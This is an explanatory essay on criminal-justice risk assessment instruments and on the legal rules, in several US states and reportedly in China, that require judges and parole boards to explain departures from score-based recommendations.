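# Judges, Risk Scores and the Duty to Explain Departures

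## Risk scores in court and the duty to explain a departure

In criminal justice, a risk score is a number, calculated by an official or a computer from facts about a person, that ranks how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again. Judges see these scores when they set bail and pass sentence, and parole boards see them when they decide whom to release from prison. Many scores come with a recommended decision. Judges can usually decide otherwise, but in some places they must give a reason. People disagree about whether this duty makes judges think harder before departing from a recommendation or just discourages them from departing from it.

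### How a score is made

*Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature*, defines a risk factor as any item that correlates statistically with an outcome and comes before it, whether or not it causes the outcome. For example, missing a court date last year is a risk factor for missing the next one if people who did so miss it more often than others do, whatever their reasons were. A risk assessment instrument is a fixed list of such factors with a rule for adding them up.

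Kentucky had one that anybody could work out with a pencil. From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers there (court employees who interview people after an arrest) filled in a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. The state's pretrial agency had built it from its own court records, using a regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each fact went along with pretrial misconduct in past cases. Pretrial misconduct means failing to appear in court or getting arrested again while awaiting trial. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, prints the questions and their weights:

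| Answer that earns points | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address, or under twelve months in the area | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for failing to appear, or an earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour | 2 |
| Earlier failure to appear on a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
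| Prior misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| Prior felony convictions | 1 |
| Prior convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

The opposite answers add no points, so totals range from 0 to 24. Officers classed 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A pending case adds 7 points, enough for moderate risk by itself, while prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions together add 4.

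The police arrest Cole, an invented defendant, for a minor theft while an earlier case against him is still open (7 points). He once missed a court date (2). He has three misdemeanour convictions for drugs in the past five years, which count both as misdemeanours (2) and as a history of drug abuse (2). He has a job and a settled address, which add no points. His total is 13, and the pretrial officer who phones the judge reports a moderate risk.

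Now suppose Cole lost the job last week and has nobody to support him. This adds one point, bringing his score to 14, and the officer reports a high risk. Kentucky's officers gave judges the risk level but not the points, so going from 13 to 14 moves Cole from the same reported level as a defendant with 6 points to the same level as one with 24.

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 tied a release decision to the two lower risk levels. In the 2025 text that FindLaw reproduces, the judge is to release a low-risk defendant on recognisance (a promise to come back) or on an unsecured bond, which requires no payment before release. The same applies to a moderate-risk defendant, but the judge must also consider added conditions such as GPS tracking or drug testing. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. So a judge who wants Cole to pay money before he leaves jail has to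 give a reason if he has 13 points, but not if he has 14.

The weights were a choice, and they were different until 17 March 2011. The older version of the checklist gave 5 points for a pending case where the newer one gave 7, and high risk began at 13. A person with a pending case, misdemeanour convictions, a drug history, no verified address and no verified means of support had 10 or 11 points under the old weights, a moderate risk, and 14 under the new ones, a high risk.

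### Prediction, level and recommendation

People tend to call this whole system "the algorithm". Albright rightly objects to this, because the term conflates a prediction, a risk level and a recommendation.

Anyone with court records can check a prediction afterwards. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, did so for 10,872 felony cases in two judicial districts of New Mexico. Of the defendants with the lowest score for missing court, 90% came to their hearings, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. The scores clearly distinguish groups by risk, but they leave much uncertain about any individual defendant, since nearly half of the highest-risk group came to court.

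A risk level is a band of scores, and its name gives only a ranking. "High" means higher than "moderate", not that the bad outcome is nearly certain or even always more likely than not. When DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, followed up probation cases scored with COMPAS, 16.9% of the low-risk people had a new arrest, compared with 32.7% of the medium-risk and 53.8% of the high-risk. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean something like a 90% chance has misread the label, which doesn't give a probability.

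A recommendation is the decision that a policy attaches to a risk level. Data alone cannot show that the recommendation is right, because that depends on how many missed hearings and new arrests a community will accept to keep people out of jail before trial.

In Kentucky, the same checklist and predictions could have supported very different policies. About 90% of cases there were low or moderate risk, so the 2011 law recommended release without money bail for about 90% of defendants. Judges had been granting it to 32%. Albright calculates that a legislature that wanted to keep existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4, but Kentucky's chose below 14. With a cut-off of 2, the law would have recommended money bail more often than judges were already setting it. Cole, who scored 13, gets a recommendation of release only under the cut-off of 14.

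Virginia instead based its cut-off on the need for prison space. The state abolished parole in 1994 and needed to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. According to *Assessing Risk*, the sentencing commission therefore set the cut-off on its instrument for drug and property offenders at the score that would divert 25% of them from prison if judges followed it consistently. Those below the cut-off did reoffend less: 12% of the low-risk drug offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 44% of the rest.

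The most widely discussed bail instrument, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), comes with no recommendation. Under the *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that supports the PSA's users, each locality writes its own grid matching pairs of scores to levels of supervision. These grids treat high-risk defendants differently. In Davis County, Utah, the Utah Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* gives them extra reminders of their court dates, or practical help in getting there, along with closer reporting. A grid from Mesa County, Colorado, which the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance offers as a sample, combines risk with the seriousness of the charge. For the highest-risk defendants facing the most serious charges, its options are intensive supervision or detention.

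Even the PSA's supporters have trouble separating prediction from policy. A person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low, but many people would object to releasing that person without conditions. The guide allows localities to add instructions for such charges, up to the highest level of supervision regardless of the scores. Yet Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* warns against automatic increases for serious charges, arguing that they undermine the research behind the tool. It also tells localities to keep detention out of the grid.

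### Where courts use scores, and which ones

Four decisions come up repeatedly. At a bail hearing, which often takes place within a day of the arrest and lasts only minutes, a judge sets the conditions on which a person awaiting trial may leave jail. One such condition is money bail, where the person must first pay or pledge a sum. Release without money bail is called non-financial release. At sentencing, the judge fixes the punishment after a conviction, and the score usually bears on whether the person goes to prison or gets an alternative. A parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison. In sex-offender registration, a court or board decides whether a person convicted of a sex offence must report an address to the police, for how long, and how much of this information the public may see.

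The instruments differ in what goes into them and in how much an outsider can find out:

- The PSA uses nine factors, all of them to do with age, the current charge and the criminal record. It yields two scores from 1 to 6, for missing court and for a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*. The points are public.
- COMPAS is a commercial product of the company equivant, formerly Northpointe, which sells versions for bail, jail, probation, prison and parole. It gives scores from 1 to 10. Each score covers roughly a tenth of the people assessed, so a 7 is a place in a queue and not a 70% chance of anything.
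- Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment serves sentencing. For larceny it has five factors, among them the offender's age and gender.

Cole scores differently on the PSA. The scoring sheet in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives him 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for a prior conviction and 2 for the missed court date, if it fell within the past two years. Four points convert to a 4 on the six-point scale for the risk of missing court. Losing his job doesn't affect the score, because the PSA has no question about work.

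Courts have continued to adopt risk scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that adopted the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere, including Los Angeles County. Three of the counties joined in 2026. Severson and colleagues report that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had the PSA by December 2025. Some places use other instruments. Of eleven counties that named their instrument in a survey for *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina*, six used the PSA, four used a version of a Virginia bail instrument and one had made its own. In 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, found that every state used some kind of criminal justice algorithm in at least one place. These figures measure adoption, and judges may hardly look at a score that their court has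 adopted.

### Departures, and having to explain them

A departure, which many sources call an override, is a decision that differs from the recommendation. A harsher departure restricts the person more than the recommendation does, and a more lenient one restricts the person less. The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation. There can be no departure without a recommendation, so the rule doesn't apply to Cole once his fourteenth point leaves him without one.

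A departure rule allows a departure only if the decision-maker takes an extra step, such as stating a reason, meeting a standard of proof or getting someone's approval. Kentucky's rule required very little. A judge who wanted money bail for a moderate-risk defendant could say a few words to the pretrial officer by phone, and Albright gives "flight risk" as an example. A boilerplate reason is a stock phrase like this that satisfies the rule without referring to the case.

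Some people expect a duty to explain to make judges think, because a judge must have a reason before writing one down, and a hunch that felt solid at the hearing may look thin on paper. Others expect it to make judges defer, because explaining a departure takes effort and leaves a record with the judge's name on it, while following the recommendation takes no extra work and lets the judge blame somebody else if the defendant commits a crime. Deference was a worry even without the duty. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) remarked that for some the tools had already become a substitute for judgement. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it.

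Both camps should expect fewer departures, so a fall in their number cannot show which is right. It would help to know which departures disappeared. Careless ones should disappear in either case, but well-founded ones should remain if judges are thinking harder and disappear if judges are deferring. If boilerplate explanations are enough, perhaps nothing changes. Deference is not always bad for the defendant. With 13 points in Kentucky, Cole would want a judge who defers, since the recommendation is to release him. In a county whose grid suggests detention, he would want a judge willing to depart from it.

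The legal question falls under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty. Five parts of due process apply to risk scores. Notice means the person learns the score and what went into it. A chance to contest means the person can correct a wrong answer, or argue that the score deserves little weight, before the judge decides. An individual decision means the judge weighs this person's circumstances instead of simply applying the average for everyone with the same points. Reasons are the judge's explanation of the decision. Review means another judge or a higher court can examine the decision and change it, which is hard to do without reasons.

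Courts differ in how far they let defendants check and contest their scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print all nine factors and all three results on every report, so that a defendant who sees the report can spot an error. The workings of COMPAS are a trade secret, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) Wisconsin's highest court upheld a sentence even though the defendant could not inspect them. Kentucky's bail calls took place without the defendant, and its officers counted an address as verified only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's phone, confirmed it. If only four of Cole's friends answered, his address would count as unverified and his score would rise from 13 points to 15, and he would not be on the call to explain why to the judge. The departure rule would not help him either, because at 15 points the judge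 has nothing to depart from and so owes no explanation under the rule.

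## How departure rules are written

Whoever drafts a departure rule has to decide which departures need a reason, what form the reason takes (a few spoken words, a written passage or a ticked box), how good it has to be, who checks it, and what happens if it is missing. The rules below are mostly clear about the first two and vaguer about the rest. They rarely specify the consequence of a missing reason, so courts have had to decide this case by case.

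| Rule | Departures that need a reason | Form | Standard | Who checks | If the reason is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, bail | Release orders harsher or more lenient than recommended | Written, in the release order | None stated | Appeal courts | The judge has to write one |
| California, bail (draft, never in force) | None, for judges | None, for judges | Score gets "significant weight" | Not covered | Not covered |
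| New York, parole | Refusals that go against the scores | Written, naming the COMPAS scale | "Individualized" | The parole board's appeals unit, then a court | New hearing |
| Michigan, parole | Refusing a prisoner with a high guidelines score, or releasing one with a low score | Written | "Substantial and compelling objective reasons", with a closed list for refusals | Courts, if the prosecutor or victim appeals a release; lawmakers, through yearly counts of refusals | Not covered |
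| New York, sex-offender registration | Both harsher and more lenient | Findings and conclusions | More likely than not for a lower level; clear and convincing evidence for a higher one | Appeal courts | The appeal court can supply its own |

### Which departures need a reason

In January 2017, New Jersey rebuilt its bail system around release without money. Under the procedure described in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), a pretrial officer scores the defendant on the PSA, then runs the scores and the charge through the state's own grid, the Decision Making Framework, to get a recommendation. If a judge's order on release or its conditions contradicts that recommendation, the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021) require the judge to explain why "in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release".

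Suppose Cole is in New Jersey and the recommendation is that he see a pretrial officer once a month. A judge who orders weekly visits must explain why, and so must a judge who releases him without any reporting. A judge who jails him signs no release document, so on a literal reading the duty doesn't cover detention, the harshest departure available. This gap matters little because *Contents of pretrial detention order*, in the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023), requires written findings and reasons for every detention, whatever the officer recommended.

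The effect is lopsided all the same. Jailing someone takes the same amount of writing whether or not it goes against the recommendation, while releasing someone takes an explanation only if it does. (Detention is still the harder order to get overall. The prosecutor has to ask for it and has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above "more likely than not", that no release conditions would be enough.)

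Since September 2017, *Parole release decision-making*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, has required the parole board to give "an individualized reason" when it refuses release and the refusal "departs from" the prisoner's COMPAS risk and needs scores. The board must also name the scale it is departing from. Under this clause, it need not explain releasing a prisoner with high scores. COMPAS makes no recommendations, so the regulation in effect turns low scores into a recommendation to release. But it sets no cut-off, so it is unclear whether refusing to release a prisoner with middling scores counts as a departure.

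Michigan's parole rule applies to high and low scores but not to those in the middle. The state's parole guidelines produce a score from the offence, the prisoner's criminal record, conduct in prison and work in prison programmes, and may also count a statistical risk screening and age, so the score is part prediction and part policy. A total of +3 or more puts a prisoner in the group with a "high probability of parole", as the Michigan Supreme Court explains in *In re Parole of McBrayer* (2023). The label refers to the chance of release, and the group contains the prisoners the state considers safest. CAPPS, a Michigan group that campaigned on prison policy, notes in *Why the Legislature Must Define "Substantial and Compelling Reasons" for Parole Denials* that nobody with more than a 5% risk of committing an assaultive offence is placed in this group.

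Under the Michigan Legislature's *Corrections Code of 1953*, the parole board needs written reasons to deny parole to a prisoner in the high-probability group or grant it to one in the low-probability group. For prisoners in between, neither decision counts as a departure.

Whether a decision counts as a departure depends on how the recommendation is set. In New Jersey, police charged Hassan Travis, who had no criminal record and had never missed court, with first-degree robbery after a shooting in Newark. He received the lowest possible score on both PSA scales. The state's framework still recommended against release, because it did so for anyone charged with first-degree robbery, escape, manslaughter, sexual assault, carjacking or any of seven weapons offences. The judge detained Travis, and would have had to explain a departure from the recommendation if he had been released because of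 his low scores.

The state's bail statute presumes detention for people charged with murder or a crime that carries a life sentence, and release for everyone else. A court rule then in force let a judge treat a recommendation against release as sufficient evidence for detention, so a charge on the framework's longer list could be enough to detain someone. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court rewrote the rule so that a recommendation based on the charge alone can no longer justify detention, except for the crimes the statute singles out. The court kept the framework's recommendations and the duty to explain departures from them. Justice Albin, who agreed with the result, hoped the court would soon address the "seeming incongruity" between the framework and the statute.

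The New Jersey courts' *Directive #08-22* records a later amendment in which lawmakers required pretrial officers to recommend against release for specified firearms offences. Every release on such a charge therefore departs from the recommendation and needs a written explanation, even without a change to the departure rule itself.

### What counts as a reason

New Jersey's statute calls for "an explanation" but sets no standard for it. Kentucky's bail law was even looser as judges applied it over the phone. The other rules are meant to be stricter, but their approaches differ considerably.

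A draft rule in California addressed how much weight judges should give a risk score. A 2018 law, S.B. 10, would have replaced money bail with risk assessment across the state, but opponents forced a referendum and voters rejected the law in November 2020 (Ballotpedia, *California Elimination of Cash Bail Referendum (2020)*). Before the vote, the Judicial Council of California, the state's judicial policy body, circulated the draft rule in *Criminal Procedure* (2018). It would have required judges and pretrial officers to give the score "significant weight". But the score was "not determinative", and judges could not use it as the sole basis for most decisions or let it replace their independent judgement. They would also have had to consider that scores describe groups and cannot predict what one person will do, and whether research had raised questions about the instrument's fairness.

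In its *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, the advocacy group Upturn called this combination confusing and predicted that judges would use the score in whatever way suited them in each case. Human Rights Watch (2018) opposed both the law's reliance on scores and the discretion it gave judges, and thought the drafts put little meaningful check on that discretion.

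Both criticisms seem right. The drafts did not require judges to give reasons, though they required them from pretrial officers, who would have decided whether to release medium-risk people before their first court appearance. A judge could give the score great weight or none, and the resulting order might look the same. Without written reasons to compare with the instruction, a court of appeal would have had trouble telling whether the judge had followed it.

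(Had the rule survived, it would now operate within narrower limits. Advancing Pretrial's *California Court Upholds Constitutional Pretrial Decisions* (2026) reports a ruling of 30 April 2026 that courts may detain only people whom the state constitution makes eligible for detention. No score, however heavily weighted, adds anyone to that group.)

New York's parole regulation requires an "individualized" reason for departing from a risk score, and *Green v Towns* concerns what counts as one. Yvette Green was serving 25 years to life for murder in the death of a young sister in her care. At her interview in July 2022, a parole commissioner noted her low COMPAS scores with approval. The board still denied her parole. Its decision acknowledged the low scores, "which this panel departs from, particularly felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement", but did not explain the departure further.

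In *Green v Towns* (2024), the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, set the refusal aside. The judge found that the board had neither specified a scale nor given an individualised reason. The finding about the scale is a bit harsh, since "Criminal Involvement" is one of the scales in Green's report. The finding about the reason is hard to dispute. The board later argued that it had departed because of her lack of judgement and compassion, but the judge held that it had relied solely on the seriousness of the crime.

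A low score is a prediction that someone is unlikely to offend again. A board can accept that prediction and still refuse release because the crime was terrible. Such a board isn't disagreeing with the COMPAS prediction, so asking it which scale it departs from invites it to invent a disagreement. New York courts have limited this kind of refusal by other means, holding that the seriousness of the offence can't be the only ground. In *Cobaugh, Susan M. vs. New York State Board of Parole* (2025), another trial judge found both that the board had concentrated almost exclusively on the crime and that it had failed to follow the regulation.

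*Post-interview requirements and considerations*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, already requires that every prisoner refused parole receive detailed, individual reasons in writing within two weeks. The departure clause only ties those reasons to a particular scale, which gives the prisoner another ground for challenging the decision.

Michigan has tried two standards. From 1992 the parole board needed "substantial and compelling reasons stated in writing" to depart from its guidelines. In sentencing cases, the state's courts had defined such a reason as an objective and verifiable one that "keenly or irresistibly grabs our attention" and exists only in exceptional cases, but they let the parole board use subjective reasons as well. *In re Parole of Brian Lee Todd*, for example, concerned a prisoner who scored +11, far above the +3 threshold. The board refused him parole in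 2008 partly because he had "expressed no empathy or remorse". The ACLU of Michigan complained that the board could insert opinions of this kind without evidence.

In 2018 lawmakers added the word "objective" and a closed list of eleven grounds for refusing high-probability prisoners. Some grounds are facts anyone could check, such as a pending felony charge, but others still leave room for opinion. The board may refuse a prisoner whose plan for life outside doesn't adequately address the risks, although it must explain in detail what is wrong with the plan. It may also rely on a psychological evaluation from the past three years that found a high risk. The board also needs "substantial and compelling objective reasons" to release a low-probability prisoner, but it can choose those reasons without a list.

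The corrections department must report to lawmakers every year how many high-probability prisoners the board refused on each ground, so the list works much like a set of tick-boxes. The counts reveal patterns that free-form reasons would not. If half of all refusals cited inadequate plans, a legislator could ask why. Like most tick-box records, though, the counts don't show whether the ground the board chose fitted the prisoner.

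The new standard will take a long time to have much effect because it covers only offences committed on or after 12 December 2018. A prisoner with a ten-year minimum for a crime in 2019 will usually reach the board around 2029. Prisoners already serving long terms in 2018 stay under the old wording. The closed list never applies to life sentences.

### Proving the case for another level

Three systems, in New York, Michigan and New Jersey, enforce a presumption through hearings. New York's, which covers sex-offender registration, has the most developed departure law. Before a person convicted of a sex offence leaves prison, a state board fills in a points form called the Risk Assessment Instrument. Up to 70 points makes the person presumptively level one, 110 or more makes level three, and the range between makes level two. The presumptive level stands unless somebody proves a case for another.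 Level one generally means registering every year for 20 years. Levels two and three mean registering for life, and the public can see more about the person at higher levels.

A judge sets the final level after a hearing and may depart from the presumptive one in either direction. The instrument's official guidelines expect departures to be "the exception – not the rule". The New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Gillotti* (2014) laid down three steps for a defendant who wants a lower level:

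1. The defendant points to a circumstance "of a kind or to a degree" that the guidelines don't adequately take into account. This is a question of law.
2. The defendant proves that the circumstance exists in this case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not.
3. The judge weighs everything and decides whether the presumptive level overstates the person's danger and risk of reoffending.

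The state's appeal courts had disagreed about the second step, and some had demanded more proof. Prosecutors who want a higher level must meet the heavier burden of clear and convincing evidence, as *People v. Belle* restates. On paper, then, the law makes it harder to raise a level than to lower one.

Gillotti won the argument about the standard, but when the case went back, the New York Appellate Division in *People v Gillotti* applied the lighter burden to an expert's report and testimony from friends and relatives, and still found no ground for a departure. Not every trial judge adopted the change. In *People v Anthony*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided nine years after *Gillotti*, the trial judge had again required clear and convincing evidence from the defendant. The burden on the side seeking a higher level does sometimes affect the result. In the New York case *People v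 Washington*, a trial judge raised the possibility of a higher level when neither the board nor the prosecutor had requested one, and the appeal court returned the defendant to level one because there was no clear and convincing evidence to support the increase.

Much of the argument is now about the first step, and whether a defendant can rely on a factor the form already covers. Hikeem Green, convicted of sex trafficking, scored 115 points, just over the line for level three. By the time of a second hearing, he had lived in the community for three and a half years and had started a trucking business. The form adds points for an unsuitable home or job, and he had received none, so prosecutors argued that the guidelines had already taken his job and family support into account.

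Four of the seven judges on the New York Court of Appeals rejected that argument in *The People v. Hikeem Green*, decided on 28 May 2026. A score of zero points shows only that a person's situation isn't bad, and an unusually good situation may lower the risk to a degree that the form misses. Green still lost, because he hadn't proved that his support would make him less likely to reoffend.

The other three judges agreed that he should lose but objected to the new rule. Most hearings take place before release, when a job and a supportive family may still be only plans. If the plans fall through, prosecutors generally can't ask for a higher level unless the person commits a new crime, but the person can ask for a lower one every year. The majority replied that a judge can give shaky plans little weight at the third step, which is a reasonable answer if judges do so.

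On the same day, the court applied the same idea against a defendant, Townsend. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2026), the form gives the maximum of 10 points to anyone who offends within three years at liberty after an earlier felony or sex crime. Townsend had offended after only eight months, and the court accepted that the form gave too little weight to so short a gap. A circumstance already scored on the form can therefore now support a departure in either direction if it is extreme enough.

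### A strong presumption behind a weak score

How much these rules protect anyone depends on whether the form predicts anything. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) writes that nobody has properly tested it, and that in the one examination researchers carried out, it predicted reoffending about as well as chance and the seriousness of future harm worse than chance. The group adds that the predictions were therefore right less than half the time, but that doesn't follow, since how often a prediction is right also depends on how common reoffending is. The NYCLU campaigns on this issue, and one examination is weak evidence. But the state ought to have better evidence, because it presumes the form is right in every hearing, and the NYCLU's account suggests it doesn't.

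Suppose that 10% of everyone on the register will commit another sex offence. If the form ranks people no better than chance, about 10% of those at level three will do so, and about 10% of those at level one. In New York's probation follow-up of COMPAS, by contrast, new arrests were about three times as common in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group. A presumption in favour of a score like that steers judges towards real information about groups, even if it misleads them about some individuals. The presumption is just as strong when the score is no better than chance and contains no information about who will reoffend.

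A departure doesn't fix a label that is wrong for a whole group. The three steps are designed for an unusual person who gets the wrong result from a generally sound form. Someone at level three whose risk is no higher than anyone else's may have nothing unusual to point to, because he is typical of a badly labelled group. The first step has no obvious place for him to argue that the group's label is wrong.

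Defendants in New York have asked judges to consider instruments other than the state's own form. In *People v McFarland* (New York Supreme Court, 2010), the defendant challenged the form's validity and asked the judge to use the Static-99, a different instrument for assessing sex offenders. In *People v Curry* (New York Appellate Division), the defence offered results from a later version of the Static-99 and from a Vermont instrument. The prosecutor answered that New York relied on its own form instead, and the trial judge kept the presumptive level two.

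One argument for a presumption is consistency, since two people with the same record get the same starting level whichever judge they draw. That has some value even if the score predicts poorly, but any fixed list of factors would provide it, including one that predicts better. A rule-maker who wants departures to be rare should first show that the score predicts better than the judges who would depart from it.

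### Who checks the reason, and what happens without one

In *State v. Baker* (2017), a New Jersey trial judge declined to detain a defendant whom pretrial officers wanted detained, and gave no written explanation. The state appealed, and the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for the judge to write one. This is the lightest remedy available. The judge supplies the reason after making the decision, knowing that an appeal court is waiting for it, so the reason can't have shaped the decision much.

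An appeals court in New Jersey had noticed the same gap in *State v. C.W.*, also in 2017. The trial judge seemed to have relied on low PSA scores without explaining why the court rejected the recommendation to detain. The New Jersey courts pointed out that the scores didn't take into account the several years the defendant had spent in a juvenile facility. A person in custody has few chances to miss court or get arrested on the street. If the judge had been required to explain in writing why the low scores mattered more than the recommendation, the years in custody might have come up at the hearing.

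A full explanation gives an appeal court more to examine. The New Jersey court heard Jonathan Mercedes's appeal together with Travis's. Mercedes faced charges over a shooting and then over heroin, and the framework recommended against release in both cases. The trial judge reviewed the scores, noticed that the second set counted the shooting as a "pending charge" although Mercedes hadn't yet been arrested for it, and released him with weekly monitoring.

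The Supreme Court agreed that the judge had caught an error in the score concerning the pending charge, but it faulted much of the judge's other reasoning. The judge had counted two drug convictions as one, given little weight to nine missed court dates, and doubted the evidence because of an informant's reliability, which is a question for a later stage. The court sent the case back and kept Mercedes in jail in the meantime. New Jersey's appeal courts are supposed to interfere only when a judge abuses their discretion, such as by ignoring a relevant factor or making a clear error of judgement. The court could check for such an abuse because the judge had given reasons.

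New York's parole remedy is stronger because the prisoner gets a new hearing. In *Green v Towns* the judge ordered the board either to release Yvette Green or to name each scale and give its reasons. The board can still refuse release at the new hearing, and a prisoner can end up worse off. In another case, the board refused a prisoner in November 2022 and set the next hearing 18 months away. Its appeals unit cancelled that decision because the board hadn't explained its departure from low COMPAS scores. At the new hearing, in September 2023, the board refused again and set the wait at 24 months from the first hearing, which moved the next chance of release from about May to about November 2024. A trial judge dismissed the challenge to the longer wait.

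In registration cases, a missing reason may have no consequence. The trial judge in Hikeem Green's case refused a lower level "without further explanation". The first appeal court noted the omission, decided that the record contained enough to reach its own conclusions, and upheld the refusal. This approach avoids another hearing, but it also means that an unexplained decision can be upheld just as a fully explained one can. The Court of Appeals asked only that lower courts make clear, as "best practice", which of the three steps they are deciding.

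Michigan's strict wording applies mainly to refusals, but its parole statute provides an appeal for the prosecutor or the victim when the board *grants* release. It provides none for a high-probability prisoner whom the board refuses. Enforcement of the closed list of eleven grounds therefore depends heavily on the yearly report to lawmakers, while the courts review decisions that followed the score.

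Richard McBrayer's case is an extreme example. He had pleaded guilty to sexually abusing his stepdaughter and had served 27 years with a nearly clean prison record. His score was +11. The board granted him parole in 2011, 2015, 2018 and 2020, and a court reversed each grant on appeal. In the last round, the courts reasoned that the board should have refused him parole because there were substantial and compelling reasons to do so, including the harm to the victim and a plan to house him near her.

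In 2023 the Michigan Supreme Court held that this was wrong, because good reasons for a departure permit the board to depart but don't require it to, unless no reasonable board could have followed the score. The lower courts in McBrayer's case had an example to follow in the Michigan Court of Appeals' *In re Parole of Michelle Elias*, which had reinstated another grant on similar grounds. The Supreme Court also confirmed that a board that follows the guidelines needn't explain why or acknowledge the reasons against doing so. Courts may search the record for those reasons themselves.

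### The reported Chinese rule

In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that China's Supreme People's Court required judges to consult an AI system on every case, and to explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. If the report is accurate, this rule would be far broader than any in the table, because it would cover every kind of case and departures in both directions. It would also leave a record for auditors to check.

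The court's opinion on AI in the judiciary, issued that December, contains no such duty. Under the opinion, AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, its output is for reference only, and judges remain responsible for their decisions. Users also have the right to choose whether to use AI assistance and to stop at any time. That right is hard to reconcile with a duty to consult AI, let alone a duty to justify ignoring the result. A local court's software might still prompt a judge for an explanation, and a supervisor might still expect one, but the national opinion does not support describing this as the law for all Chinese judges.

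## What a departure costs a judge

A departure can take a judge time and effort, lead to an appeal and attract blame. The judge bears most of these burdens whether or not the departure turns out to be right, so they can discourage a good departure as easily as a bad one.

### Time, words, appeals and blame

The most obvious burden of a departure is the time it takes. Suppose a judge has thirty bail cases in a morning at four minutes each, and a written reason takes another four minutes. Ten departures then add forty minutes, which must come out of lunch or other hearings. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper about college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly. So in a crowded court, the time for a written reason is harder to find, and the judge may be more willing to follow the score.

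Putting an impression into words also takes effort. A judge who has watched thousands of people promise to come back may notice something in how Cole answers questions, and may be right about it, without being able to say what it was. A list of approved factors helps with only some impressions. In North Carolina, anyone who releases certain defendants must write findings that draw on a statutory list of factors, including criminal record, housing, family ties, employment, character and mental condition. Bromell (2026), in *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release*, notes that the state's release form now has a separate section for these findings, in addition to its tick-boxes. "He has a job" fits the list and is easy to write. The list ends with "any other evidence relevant to pretrial release", but a judge whose impression fits only that category has to argue that it is relevant.

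A written reason also gives other people something to criticize. The New Jersey judge who released Jonathan Mercedes explained the decision at length, and the state's highest court criticized that explanation in detail. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), a theoretical paper on how people respond to algorithmic advice, points to a less obvious form of review, the official evaluation of judges. Evaluators look at the reasoning in judges' written opinions, which would probably have to address any departure. They aren't supposed to consider how a case turned out, but they often know, and a reason for releasing someone that seemed sensible looks worse once that person has committed a crime.

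Finally, a judge can face heavy blame when a released defendant is later accused of a serious crime. In August 2025 someone stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee, to death on a train in Charlotte, North Carolina. A magistrate (a junior judicial officer who handles first appearances) had earlier released the man now charged with killing her, who was then facing a charge of misusing the 911 emergency line. The Independent reported that he signed a written promise to come to court. Ten Republican members of Congress demanded the magistrate's removal, according to the Washington Examiner's *North Carolina GOP lawmakers call for removal of judge* (2025). The county sheriff told the radio station WHMI that people had attacked local judges on social media and that they needed extra protection. The accused has not been tried, and in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that he could not currently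 stand trial because of mental illness, according to the Associated Press' *Trial for the man charged in Ukrainian woman's killing on train* (2026).

This case is extreme, since most missed hearings don't prompt letters from Congress. But judges also seem to respond to public attention in more ordinary times. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) compared 17 bail judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who didn't, over about 39,000 hearings. Just before the vote, the judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards.

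Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, which suggests that the recommendation mattered more to judges when voters were watching. The extra detentions may still have made the public slightly safer, because the algorithm recommended detention in only a fifth of the cases Angelova and colleagues studied, and a small gain would be hard to detect with 17 judges. Albright cites the same researchers' related finding that judges decide more harshly after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

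### Why detention attracts less blame

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Nobody knows whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him, so nobody can show that the judge jailed him needlessly or prevented a crime.

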